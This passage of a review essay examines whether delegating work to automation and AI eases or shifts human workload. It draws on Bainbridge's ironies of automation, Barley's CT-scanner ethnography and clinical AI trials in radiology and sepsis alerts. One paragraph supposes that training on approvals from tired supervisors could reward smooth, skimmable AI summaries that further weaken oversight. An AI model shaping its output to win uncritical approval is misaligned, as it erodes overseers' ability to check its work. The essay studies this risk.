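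These objections are sound, and the one about the valve is the most serious, because Bainbridge was writing about people taking over after the assistant itself fails. But the lumberjack effect still lacks strong support among experts, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it may or may not apply to real workplaces. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. Laboratory failures usually come without warning or pattern, whereas operators on the job often learn which conditions disrupt their equipment, so experiments may exaggerate how much failures surprise them.

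Case studies point the other way. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviews three fields that depend heavily on technology and describes where the ironies persisted in each. Case studies can show that such failures happen to experts, but not whether more automation makes them more common.

### Average days and bad hours

If Bainbridge is right, automation can lower a supervisor's average load but increase the load when the work is hardest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant operator's load is 70 in one difficult hour out of every 40 and 50 in the rest. Automation lowers the ordinary load to 35 but raises the load in the difficult hour to 90, because the operator is out of practice and does not know how the fault began. Average load falls from 50.5 to 36.4 (28 per cent), while load in the difficult hour rises by 29 per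 cent.

A researcher who follows this operator for ten randomly chosen hours has a 78 per cent chance of seeing no difficult hours (39/40 to the tenth power). The researcher would then report a fall from 50 to 35, which is accurate for those hours. Hudson's comparison, described earlier, covered only one clinic session with each method, so it was unlikely to catch a rare failure of this kind.

Few researchers have measured mental load during a failure. Only three of the 18 experiments tested how much attention people had to spare for a second task after a breakdown, and none of the three found a link between spare attention and the degree of automation. The evidence that people perform worse after a breakdown is stronger than the evidence that they feel more loaded. People can also perform badly at low load, for instance if they have not yet noticed the failure.

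### Supervising AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents. Companies and regulators commonly rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks the system's actions, to keep agents safe. The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using agents wears away the attention, judgement and expertise this person needs.

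Supervising an agent could be harder than supervising a plant. Plant operators watch as their main job, while people who use an agent are trying to get something else done. An agent also produces plans, explanations and actions faster than anyone can read them. Operators in the plants Bainbridge described had too little to respond to, but people supervising agents may get so many permission requests that they stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Both groups can end up equally inattentive, but they may need opposite remedies, since fewer requests would help people supervising agents and might harm plant operators.

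Experienced programmers take shortcuts to keep up. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both shortcuts save effort, but because they usually work, it is hard to notice when they fail. Beginners, like the next generation of operators, may never learn the task well enough to judge the result.

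AI systems also pose a danger that the process plants of 1983 did not. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate these systems. If tired supervisors approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward smooth, confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next supervisor less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, not something they have observed.

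Their position paper contains no new measurements. Much of its evidence comes from people's own accounts, or from research on essay writing and chatbots, where nobody is supervising a long chain of actions. They consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user must authorize, and that agents change too quickly for people to learn how they behave. The second point is persuasive, because a supervisor who has learned where last year's agent went wrong may be checking the wrong places this year. But errors may also become rarer, and nobody has yet followed the same supervisors long enough to see which effect is larger.

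### Keeping the supervisor engaged

The main reply is that supervisors lose touch with the work because of how designers and employers arrange it, and that better displays, training and handovers can prevent this. Bainbridge proposed several such remedies herself. Mitchell and colleagues also want better tools, but argue that no display can make up for long sessions or for a supervisor who lacks the expertise to judge the work.

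Displays can make faults easier to notice. In experiments that *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews, making sounds louder halfway through a watch improved detection for the rest of it, and signals that people could both see and hear worked better than signals they could only see or only hear. But too many flashing red lights confuse an operator, and a display that suits normal running can hide a fault as it develops. Onnasch and her co-authors found no sign that better displays had made breakdowns less harmful, although they had too few studies to rule out an effect.

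The evidence for practice is better. In one vigilance experiment, people who had practised a detection task over several hundred trials, until it became automatic, kept up their performance throughout the watch, while performance on tasks that still needed deliberate attention declined. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis had trained people on automation failures beforehand, so their results may overstate the drawbacks of automation for people who get such training.

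Leaving part of the task to the person also helps. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) reports an experiment with pilots in which the computer either carried out the whole attack on a target or found and identified the target and let the pilot decide whether to fire. Pilots who kept that decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task. This agrees with Endsley and Kiris's findings about control, but a single final decision probably won't keep a person engaged if they make it hundreds of times a day.

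When a person has to take back the whole task, a staged handover can give them time to catch up. Bainbridge recommended that automation handle faults that develop within seconds, because no operator could respond in time. For slower faults, the operator could steady the process with a few thoroughly practised actions while working out the cause, and the automation would carry out any steps that could not wait. She based these recommendations on how fast faults develop and how long people need to understand them, and did not test them.

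Researchers disagree about whether to plant deliberate errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding known mistakes to an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them, and giving the supervisor a break or more training after a miss. Vigilance research offers some support, since people who train with frequent signals keep detecting more of them when they become rare. But Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the rate of computer failures would destroy the operator's trust. Telling supervisors that some errors are tests might reduce this problem, but supervisors who expect tests may check more carefully than usual, so the results would not show how they normally work.

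These remedies use up some of the effort that delegation saves, though some use much less than others. In the earlier example, a drafting tool cut the average time for a note from 10 minutes to 6.4. A doctor who wrote one note in ten by hand to stay in practice would average 6.8 minutes and keep 90 per cent of the saving. Mitchell and colleagues also propose that people record their own judgement before they see the system's, so that its answer does not sway them. A radiologist would then have to read the whole scan first, which removes any saving from having the program search it.

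## The case that the workplace decides the outcome

The arguments for relief and for monitoring are both about one supervisor and one system. In a hospital or a factory, several people usually share the system, and they have to decide who sets it up, who watches it and who judges that something is wrong. The remaining view is that they work out these roles in their daily dealings with one another, and that the result depends on who knows more and who has higher status.

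The best-known evidence comes from Stephen Barley's study of two Massachusetts hospitals that installed the same type of computed tomography (CT) scanner. A CT scanner takes X-ray measurements from many angles and computes cross-sections of the body from them. Operating one is supervisory control in the broader sense described earlier, because a person still chooses the settings, looks at the images as they appear and decides whether to take more.

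### Two radiology departments

Before the scanners arrived, the radiologists and technologists in a radiology department had little need to discuss their work. Technologists, who operate imaging machines, took X-rays by fixed procedures, such as four images of an arm in set positions, and could take a good X-ray without being able to read it. Only radiologists interpreted the images. According to *Summary and reflection on 'Technology as an Occasion for Structuring'*, radiologists were trained both to operate the equipment and to read its output, and technologists usually carried out their instructions without hesitation.

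CT made this separation hard to maintain. The hospitals had few standard procedures for CT scanning, and whoever ran the scanner needed some idea of what the images showed to produce scans useful for diagnosis.

Barley published the study as *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring* (1986). It grew out of his doctoral thesis, *The professional, the semi-professional, and the machines* (1984). He used ethnography, observing people at work over long periods and recording what they did. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, he began months before the scanners arrived, so he knew how the staff had behaved without them. He then followed both departments for about nine months after the scanners came into use.

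Barley reduced the conversations he heard to "scripts", recurring forms of exchange such as a technologist asking for an instruction and a radiologist giving one. He also calculated the radiologists' share of decisions about running the scanner and plotted it over time. He called a fall in this share decentralization. In *Images of Imaging*, an essay on his fieldwork, he argued that this kind of observation is compatible with statistical analysis.

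### Suburban

The hospital Barley called Suburban opened its CT unit with one radiologist and four technologists. It had hired the radiologist and two of the technologists for their CT experience and moved the other two from elsewhere in radiology. These details come from *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004), a later paper that builds a mathematical model from Barley's account.

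In the first three weeks, the staff worked out how much the technologists could decide for themselves. Without being asked, technologists explained what they had done, and the radiologist confirmed that it was right. When they asked how to run the scan, he told them which procedures he preferred and often gave his reasons. This led to long conversations about disease and how it appears on a scan, which were uncommon in other scanning areas. As the technologists proved competent, he let them decide more, and by the end of the third week they were beginning to solve problems together.

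Then five radiologists with no CT experience began to rotate through the unit. The experienced technologists knew more about the images than most of the doctors above them. When a radiologist asked an irrelevant question or made a faulty suggestion, the technologists corrected the radiologist indirectly, which Barley called clandestine teaching. Sometimes a radiologist asked a technologist outright whether an image showed disease. This role reversal made both sides uncomfortable. "It's not my job to tell them how to do their job", one technologist said nervously after such an incident. Radiologists also blamed technologists for problems that came from the equipment.

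The technologists came to believe that the radiologists knew less than they should. The radiologists feared making a serious mistake and became hostile. To save face, they withdrew to their office, and the technologists began to make the routine decisions alone. The radiologists now saw the scans only when they were complete.

### Urban

The other hospital, Urban, started with two radiologists who knew about CT, one recruited from outside and one who had kept up with the research. It transferred eight technologists from other kinds of imaging, and none had used a body scanner.

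The radiologists usually gave orders without explaining them, and sometimes contradicted their earlier instructions or took over the controls. The technologists concluded that the orders were arbitrary and that there was no method to learn, so they kept asking what to do next. The radiologists took the constant questions as a sign that the technologists were not trying to learn, and controlled them more tightly.

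After four weeks, the radiologists tried to break this dependence by staying out of the scanning area. The technologists could act alone and risk a mistake, or walk to the office and look ignorant, and they often chose the office. The interruptions irritated the radiologists, who answered with derision and accusing questions. At the end of the sixth week, the radiologists returned to the scanner and went back to giving and countermanding orders.

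The pattern changed on day 105. As at Suburban, radiologists new to CT began to rotate through the unit, but Urban also transferred out the four technologists whom the radiologists considered least competent. The new radiologists asked the technologists for advice about the scanner, and soon each group was directing the other. The radiologists stayed in the room and kept more of their traditional authority than those at Suburban, although the technologists made more of the decisions than before.

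Two similar events had opposite effects at the two hospitals. When radiologists left the scanning room, Suburban's technologists took charge and Urban's became more dependent. When inexperienced radiologists arrived, radiologists and technologists drew apart at Suburban and began to cooperate at Urban. Urban's radiologists also wanted fewer questions, but the attempt to make technologists independent led to more, which shows that the actual division of labour can be very different from the planned one.

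Barley concluded that identical scanners had set off similar social processes but "led to divergent forms of organization". Johnson, Langley and colleagues (2007), who reprinted his article in a book on business strategy, call it "an extremely well designed piece of micro-level research".

### A model of who learns what

Barley suggested that the distribution of expertise might explain the difference, but did not specify which expertise mattered or how. Black and colleagues tried to specify both with a computer simulation. They distinguished operating knowledge, the ability to run the scanner, from diagnostic knowledge, the ability to interpret its images. They also replaced Barley's single scale from centralized to decentralized with three patterns. In collaboration, both occupations learn. In professional dominance, radiologists run the scanner and technologists do not learn. In occupational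 separation, technologists run it and radiologists stay away.

| Phase | Began | Radiologists experienced with CT | Technologists experienced with CT | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suburban 1 | Day 1 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 4 | Collaboration |
| Suburban 2 | Day 21 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 4, and 2 with three weeks' practice | Occupational separation |
| Urban 1 | Day 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | Professional dominance |
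| Urban 2 and 3 | After 4 weeks | 2 of 2 | 0 of 8 | Professional dominance |
| Urban 4 | Day 105 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 4 | Collaboration |

The model represents a group's operating knowledge as the share of scanning procedures it can carry out. Technologists perform every procedure they know, even if radiologists know it too. Radiologists perform those that only they know. When nobody knows a procedure, the group with more knowledge is more likely to attempt it. Each group then learns at a speed that depends on the gap between the share of procedures it is handling and the share it already knows:

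speed of learning = (share of decisions made − share of procedures known) ÷ time needed to learn

Black and colleagues inferred the starting values from Barley's descriptions. They set the radiologists' operating knowledge at 50 per cent in both hospitals, and the technologists' at 30 per cent in Suburban and 10 per cent in Urban. The model's first day then looks like this:

| Procedures | Suburban | Urban |
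|---|---|---|
| Technologists know them and perform them | 30% | 10% |
| Only radiologists know them and perform them | 35% | 45% |
| Nobody knows them | 35% | 45% |
| Technologists' share of the unknown procedures | 26% | 4% |
| Technologists' share of all decisions | 39% | 12% |

The technologists' share of the unknown procedures assumes that each group's chance of attempting them is proportional to the square of its knowledge. This fits the paper's description of a mild preference for the more skilled group. (The printed equation squares the whole denominator, which would favour technologists even when both groups knew the same amount.)

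Suburban's technologists therefore handle a share of decisions about 9 percentage points above their level of knowledge, compared with less than 2 points at Urban, so they learn more than five times as fast at the start. As they learn, they make more of the decisions and learn from those too. At Urban, the radiologists benefit from the same loop and the technologists hardly improve. Over 260 simulated days, a modest difference in starting skill becomes a large difference in who runs the scanner.

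The model can explain why Suburban's radiologists left the room only by including diagnostic knowledge as well as operating knowledge. Both groups gain diagnostic knowledge only while they work on scans together. If technologists know things about the images that radiologists don't, radiologists risk an embarrassing reversal of roles, and in the model even a small risk makes them much less likely to attend. Once they stay away, neither group learns much about diagnosis, so the gap persists.

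The same rule explains why things ended better at Urban. Its technologists had spent 15 weeks taking orders and had learned little about diagnosis, so they did not threaten the new radiologists, who stayed and learned. Excluding the technologists earlier had delayed their training, but it made cooperation easier later.

### Why balanced expertise comes out ahead

Black and colleagues then varied each group's starting knowledge and recorded how much the department could do after nine simulated months. They measured this as the average of the technologists' operating knowledge and the radiologists' diagnostic knowledge, the knowledge each occupation is supposed to contribute. "Low", "medium" and "high" mean operating knowledge of 10, 50 and 90 per cent, with diagnostic knowledge rising alongside it.

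| Radiologists' starting knowledge | Technologists low | Technologists medium | Technologists high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 55% | 75% |
| Medium | 56% | 98% | 85% |
| High | 55% | 81% | 96% |

The three balanced departments reach 96 per cent or more, and the others fall short. When radiologists know much more, they run the scanner themselves and the technologists get no practice. Expert radiologists with novice technologists reach 55 per cent, which is what one would get if the radiologists learned everything and the technologists stayed at 10 per cent for nine months. When technologists know more, the radiologists withdraw and neither group learns from the other. Balance speeds up learning because each group gets to do the work it learns from and neither drives the other away.

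Extra expertise can therefore make a department worse. A unit of novices ends at 99 per cent, but if it hires moderately skilled technologists and leaves the radiologists untrained, it ends at 55 per cent. Black and colleagues advise managers to consider how expertise is spread as well as how much there is. Where a hospital can't hire a balanced team, they suggest joint training, which helped teams of doctors, nurses and technicians adopt less invasive surgery.

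The advice is sensible, but the table supports it less strongly than the percentages suggest. It shows what staff know after nine months, not how accurately they diagnosed patients or how many they scanned badly during that time. The novice team starts with 15 per cent of the useful knowledge and the expert team with 90 per cent. The novices finish slightly ahead, but few hospitals would choose them. Barley's data do not cover the quality of diagnoses, and the model assumes that doctors who take part in scanning learn to interpret the images correctly.

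The model also leaves out teaching within an occupation, so its experienced technologists cannot train the others. It applies to a workplace where one group has clear authority over the other and can choose whether to be present. Black and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that the theory doesn't cover workplaces with smaller differences in power or more than two occupations. They also built the model from the two cases it reproduces, so its fit to those cases doesn't test it independently. An independent test would require predicting the outcome at a third hospital before its scanner arrived.

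### What the reanalysis disputes

Hunter (2010), in *Same technology, different outcome?*, reanalysed Barley's data with three changes to the statistics and questioned whether the two departments had changed as differently as Barley reported.

Hunter applied an arcsine transformation to the shares of decisions, which Barley had used as they stood. Shares can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent, and they vary less near those limits than in the middle, which can distort a regression, the fitting of a line to data. The transformation is a standard way to even out this variation. Hunter also replaced Barley's straight line, which assumes that the share changes by the same amount every day, with a power curve, which allows rapid change at first and slower change later. Finally, Hunter used fewer dummy variables. These let a regression line jump or bend when a new phase begins, so an analyst who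 includes more of them can find more phases.

With these changes, the departments did not differ in how fast they decentralized or in how many phases they went through. Barley had counted two phases at Suburban and four at Urban.

Hunter's result weakens the statistical case that the two departments followed different paths. It is not evidence that they worked alike, because the statistics measure the share of decisions technologists made, not how people dealt with each other. Two departments can shift decisions to technologists at the same rate while the radiologists stay in the room in one and hide in the office in the other. Failing to find a difference in the rates also does not prove that there was none, especially with a less flexible model, which can detect fewer kinds of difference.

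Later summaries show how much depends on what counts as a different outcome. *AcaWiki's Technology as an occasion for structuring* contrasts doctors and technicians who worked side by side with others who worked separately. Talking About Organizations describes similar results reached by different paths. Hunter recommends that researchers state in advance what standard they will use to call two outcomes different, expect varied outcomes from the start, and account for both the observable properties of a technology and the setting in which people use it. A purely social explanation would miss the effect of the scanner itself, which gave technologists in both hospitals a larger part in decisions that radiologists had controlled.

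### Social process or staff experience?

The most serious problem is that a comparison of two sites cannot separate the effects of daily interactions from those of staff experience. Half of Suburban's technologists had used CT before, and none of Urban's had. Perhaps the people who know the machine end up in charge of it, and the conversations Barley recorded only reflected this. Urban also had twice as many technologists, and its radiologists may have been more domineering.

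Inexperienced radiologists arrived after three weeks at Suburban and after fifteen at Urban, where the weakest technologists left at the same time. Either difference could have contributed to the result, so the arrivals are not a clean natural test.

Black and colleagues reproduced what happened at both hospitals with the same equations, changing only the starting knowledge and the staffing. This partly supports the view that the workplace decides the outcome, since the same scanner led to different results. But in the model, daily interactions have no independent effect. They carry forward the effects of hiring and rotation, and a manager who knew the starting skills could predict the outcome. The view is therefore more convincing as a claim about staffing and authority than about people freely negotiating their roles.

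Barley found that the radiologists at Suburban left the scanning room because they found it humiliating to learn from people ranked below them, which a list of qualifications would not have shown. They had every formal right to stay, and would have learned more if they had. It would take field studies of other technicians and of imaging departments that now use AI to show whether this happens widely.

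### Who carries the load

Neither Barley nor Black and colleagues measured mental load. Barley observed work and counted decisions, and Black and colleagues' model simulates knowledge. Their studies can't show whether the scanner made anyone's work more or less demanding, but they show who made the decisions, and so who probably carried the mental load that came with them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one scan requires 20 decisions about how to run the machine. If the radiologists' share falls from 60 to 20 per cent, they make 4 decisions instead of 12, and the technologists make 16 instead of 8. A questionnaire on mental load would probably show a lower load if only radiologists answered it, and a higher one if only technologists did. The trials of note-drafting tools asked the clinicians who used the tools, so they could not have detected load that moved to someone else in the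 clinic.

The total mental load can change when decisions move from one person to another. A decision that worries an inexperienced radiologist may be routine for a technologist who has made it a hundred times, so the total can fall when decisions go to the more skilled person. Poor working relations can also add load that nobody planned for. Suburban's technologists had to work out the right answer and then find a way to say it without giving offence. At Urban, every trip to the office embarrassed the technologists and interrupted the radiologists. Staff at both hospitals would probably have reported some of this as frustration on the NASA-TLX, but nobody gave it to them.

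The Suburban radiologists who withdrew may also have reduced their load in a way that would cause problems later. They saw only finished scans, so they learned less about how the settings affected the images and were less able to notice a badly made scan. Like Bainbridge's operators, they lost touch with their equipment, but they did so by avoiding the people running it, whereas the operators' work had been automated.

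If the workplace decides the outcome, the change in each occupation's mental load should depend more on expertise and authority than on which product the department bought. Researchers could test this by giving both occupations a load questionnaire before and after their department adopts an assistant, in enough departments to compare balanced teams with unbalanced ones.

### Four questions

The three views lead to different predictions. If delegation relieves people, checking a system's work should usually take less effort than doing it, and one person should be able to supervise several assistants comfortably. If delegation replaces doing with monitoring, checking may take as much effort as doing, and each added assistant should add to the load. If the workplace decides the outcome, the planned division of labour will often not hold in daily work, and the time saved may go to someone other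 than the person who used to do the task.

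## Does checking cost less than doing? Measurements from imaging and clinical alerts

Hospitals offer some of the most direct tests of whether checking takes less effort than doing, because clinicians check the output of programs many times a day and the software often records how long each case takes. If automation relieves clinicians, they should work faster or have a lower mental load. If it shifts their effort to monitoring instead, the work should take as long as before, or longer when the output is hard to judge. If the effect depends on the workplace, results should differ between departments and between colleagues.

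Most studies of these programs timed the work or counted readings. Few measured mental load, and even fewer, including a German study of prostate scans, also observed people at work.

### Prostate scans in Bonn

Radiologists use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to look for prostate cancer and grade how suspicious the scan looks. *Prospective effects of an artificial intelligence-based computer-aided detection system for prostate imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2023) reports on a radiology department in Bonn before and after it introduced a program that detects suspicious areas. Observers timed 91 readings, 50 in the three months before the change and 41 in the three months after, and the radiologists rated their load and stress.

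The average time for a whole case rose from 17.0 to 18.8 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in highly suspicious cases, reading took 23.1 minutes instead of 15.7, an increase of 47 per cent. Ratings of load and stress did not change. The review by Gong and colleagues lists the 47 per cent rise without mentioning that it applies only to highly suspicious cases, which makes the program seem to have slowed reading more than it did.

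The study was too small to show that the program made no difference overall. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a 95 per cent range for the change in whole-case time from 1.7 minutes shorter to 5.2 minutes longer. The range should probably be wider, because the same few radiologists read many of the cases. The total work could also have increased even though the ratings did not change. If the ratings reflect how demanding each minute was, a case that takes 47 per cent longer at the same rating involves 47 per cent more total load.

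Checking could explain the slower reading. The program is most likely to mark something in highly suspicious cases, and the radiologist then has to compare each mark with the images and settle any disagreement. But the program also fitted badly into the department's work. In interviews by Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024), radiologists named delays, extra steps and the program's unstable performance as barriers. Wenderott (2025), in *Workflow Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, reports that users began with a positive attitude, but the poor fit and the slow reading of complex cases led to workarounds and frustration. Frustration is one of the six NASA-TLX scales, so either it was too mild to change the score or the ratings did not capture it.

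The manufacturer, Quantib, offered other explanations in a reply that Radiology Business published. It objected that the readers were trainees, that different trainees took part before and after the change, and that the hardware did not match the specifications. It also pointed out that the program is meant to find more cancers, which the study did not test. The change of trainees is the most serious problem. MedPath's *Effects of an AI-based software on clinical workflow and clinician outcomes*, a copy of the study's registration, lists nine planned participants, so one or two slow newcomers could have shifted the average. Inexperienced readers would also struggle most with suspicious cases, so inexperience could produce the same pattern as checking.

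### Sorting mammograms and marking them

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms independently, and colleagues discuss the doubtful cases. This double reading catches cancers that one reader would miss. But screening detects cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred, so most second readings only confirm a normal result.

A program can reduce this work by sorting the examinations so that low-risk ones get one reading instead of two. It can also mark suspicious spots, which the radiologist has to judge in addition to reading the images. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic screens 1,000 women and each reading takes 45 seconds. The program marks 300 examinations, and judging the marks takes a radiologist 30 seconds per marked examination.

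| Arrangement | Readings | Checks of marks | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading, no program | 2,000 | 0 | 25.0 hours |
| Double reading, with marks | 2,000 | 600 | 30.0 hours |
| Second reading only for the 100 riskiest examinations, with marks | 1,100 | 400 | 17.1 hours |

Marks alone could still save time if they made the reading itself quicker. In this example, radiologists would have to cut their average reading time by 9 seconds, or 20 per cent, to break even.

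The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a program that both sorted examinations by risk and marked suspicious spots (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer...*). Transpara scored the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The program marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher, but the radiologists were instructed to read the images first and turn on the marks only at the end.

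The trial reported 61,248 readings with the program and 109,692 without it, a fall of 44.2 per cent. Its other figures add up to almost exactly these totals if each consensus meeting, in which two radiologists reassess a difficult case, counts as two readings:

| Readings | With the program | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| First reading of every examination | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Second reading | 4,168 | 52,872 |
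| Consensus meetings, two readers each | 4,046 | 3,916 |
| Sum | 61,257 | 109,660 |
| Published total | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The 4,168 second readings covered 3,800 examinations that scored 10 and 368 that the program failed to score. The whole saving therefore comes from roughly 48,700 second readings that nobody had to do.

MASAI counted readings but did not time them. To cancel out the saving, the remaining readings would have to take 79 per cent longer on average (109,692 divided by 61,248 is 1.79). That is unlikely, because Transpara's makers had calibrated it so that only about three examinations in ten would score 8 or more and carry marks. But screen-reading is only part of the job, and *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, estimates that halving it would have a low to moderate effect on breast radiologists' total workload.

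This saving is worth little if the missing second reader would have caught cancers. In MASAI, radiologists found 338 cancers with the program and 262 without it, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the program and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial aimed to show that the program was no more than 20 per cent worse, and the upper limit is just inside that margin.

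The radiologists could see the risk score before they read the images. Hernström and colleagues intended this to make them less likely to recall healthy women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high ones. The trial deliberately used people's tendency to check less when they trust a system, which had made volunteers miss malfunctions in the flight simulations described earlier. The program flagged the riskiest 1.2 per cent of examinations, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them.

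Other trials have added a program without removing readings. Hernström and colleagues describe a Spanish study of program-supported double reading in which detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an arrangement in which two radiologists read as usual and the program can send further cases to the consensus meeting. Both arrangements may benefit patients, but neither is likely to reduce radiologists' work.

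### What radiologists did with the "normal" tag

The German PRAIM study is much larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed 461,818 examinations that 119 radiologists read at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every examination. The program tagged 56.7 per cent of examinations as normal in the list of cases waiting to be read. Its "safety net" alerted radiologists when they judged an examination unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious, and showed them where to look again.

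The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations with the normal tag, 30 seconds for those without a confident prediction and 99 seconds for safety-net cases. These times do not show how much time the program saved, because Eisemann and colleagues could not time the control group, and a mammogram with nothing on it is quicker to read with or without a tag. Safety-net cases took longer partly because the images were difficult, as well as because they needed a second look.

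Radiologists could also choose, for each examination, whether to use the program's viewer or their old software. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in a row in the new viewer, then switched back for the rest. They did so because the old software could enlarge all four images at once, which the new viewer could not do until an update during the study, and because consensus meetings were easier when everyone had used the same software. The designers also meant the program to help with difficult cases, but these radiologists mainly used it for the easy ones. As a result, the control group contained more suspicious examinations, and Eisemann and colleagues had to correct for this in their analysis.

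The safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of them, and 204 of the alerts, about one in eleven, led to a cancer diagnosis. If each alert added 69 seconds, the difference between the median times for safety-net and unclassified cases, the alerts took about 43 hours in total, or 13 minutes per cancer. That is a short time to spend finding a cancer, but it is still extra work.

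Checking the normal tag took far more time. Among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the program group, radiologists sent 8,032 to a consensus conference, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7 per cent and cancer detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without the program. Normal-tagged examinations took 39 seconds to read on average and the others 67, so skipping them would have saved only about 43 per cent of reading time.

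### Clear images and doubtful ones

Other studies also suggest that programs save the most time on images that turn out to be normal. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* followed 11 radiologists through four months of routine chest X-rays, with the program's results displayed automatically in some months and not in others. With the results displayed, reading times fell for normal X-rays but did not differ significantly for abnormal ones. The paper suggests that a reassuring result let radiologists report a normal image with more confidence, whereas they had to evaluate and describe any spot the program marked.

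In a Singapore test of mammogram reading, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, the program saved 18.0 seconds on images without cancer and 11.1 on images with it. Junior trainees saved about twice as much time as consultants. Unlike in Bonn, readers saved time even on images with cancer, possibly because a test does not include the delays and extra steps that the Bonn radiologists complained about.

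In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median reading time per case fell from 6 seconds to 3 with AI assistance, although two of the six readers were no faster. Diagnostic accuracy did not change significantly, but three seconds leaves little time to question the program, so the faster readings may also have been less thorough.

British researchers interviewed staff about software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. According to *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, most reported little or no effect on their work, and radiographers, who take the X-rays, found the new process more streamlined. But three radiologists who regularly reported chest X-rays said the software slowed them down because they stopped to question its flags each time. One estimated that about 90 per cent of the flags were not significant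 and that the software might cut the number of X-rays they reported from 1,500 to 1,400 a week. Over the same working hours, that would mean about 7 per cent more time per X-ray.

Averages across studies can hide these differences. In *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*, Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024) found that 67 per cent of the 33 studies that measured time reported a reduction. They also pooled 12 studies in three separate analyses, none of which showed a significant effect. Time lost on doubtful images may partly cancel time saved on clear ones, although the studies also differed in how they used the programs.

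### Drafted radiology reports

Generative AI can also draft the radiologist's written report, much as an AI scribe drafts a clinical note. A doctor can check a scribe's draft against their memory of a conversation that took place minutes earlier, but a radiologist can check a draft report only by reading the scan, which is the main part of the job. A draft can therefore reduce dictation and typing, but it can shorten interpretation only if the radiologist trusts it enough to look at the scan less carefully.

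Research on report drafting seldom addresses whether checking takes less effort than doing. El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, found many studies of image analysis and reporting, but the field commonly judges programs by their accuracy and by how quickly reports are finished. Both measures could improve while the radiologist's mental load per report rises. They also caution that the evidence comes largely from single-hospital evaluations, feasibility studies and simulations, so it mainly shows that a program can do a task.

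A study of drafted messages measured load more closely. According to Gong and colleagues, Garcia found that load fell from 61.3 to 47.3 over five weeks among 162 doctors who received drafted replies to patients. The study had no control group, and the doctors used only about a fifth of the drafts. They could also ignore a poor draft and write their own reply, which limited the harm a mistake could do. A reply to a patient is easier to check than a scan report, so the result may not carry over to radiology.

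### Alerts and decision aids

An imaging program usually comments on a case that the radiologist has to read anyway, whereas an alert can interrupt other work, and someone has to decide whether it matters. Kandaswamy and colleagues (2025), as summarized by Gong and colleagues, studied a program that warns staff in a children's emergency department that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Among 40 clinicians and nurses, the average NASA-TLX score rose from 43 to 57.

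Gong and colleagues attribute the rise to the burden of checking alerts and to alert fatigue, in which people stop responding properly because there are too many alerts. This is plausible, but Kandaswamy's study, like the others in the review, had no established measure of checking effort. Distrust alone is unlikely to explain the rise, since staff rated their trust in the program at 3.8 out of 5.

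Even an accurate alert produces mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 of 1,000 children in an emergency department have sepsis. An alert that catches 4 of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other children will go off about 54 times, 50 of them falsely. At 4 minutes each, staff spend 3.6 hours on alerts and save no time elsewhere, because they still have to examine all 1,000 children. The alert may be worthwhile if it saves a child's life, but staff cannot expect it to reduce their load.

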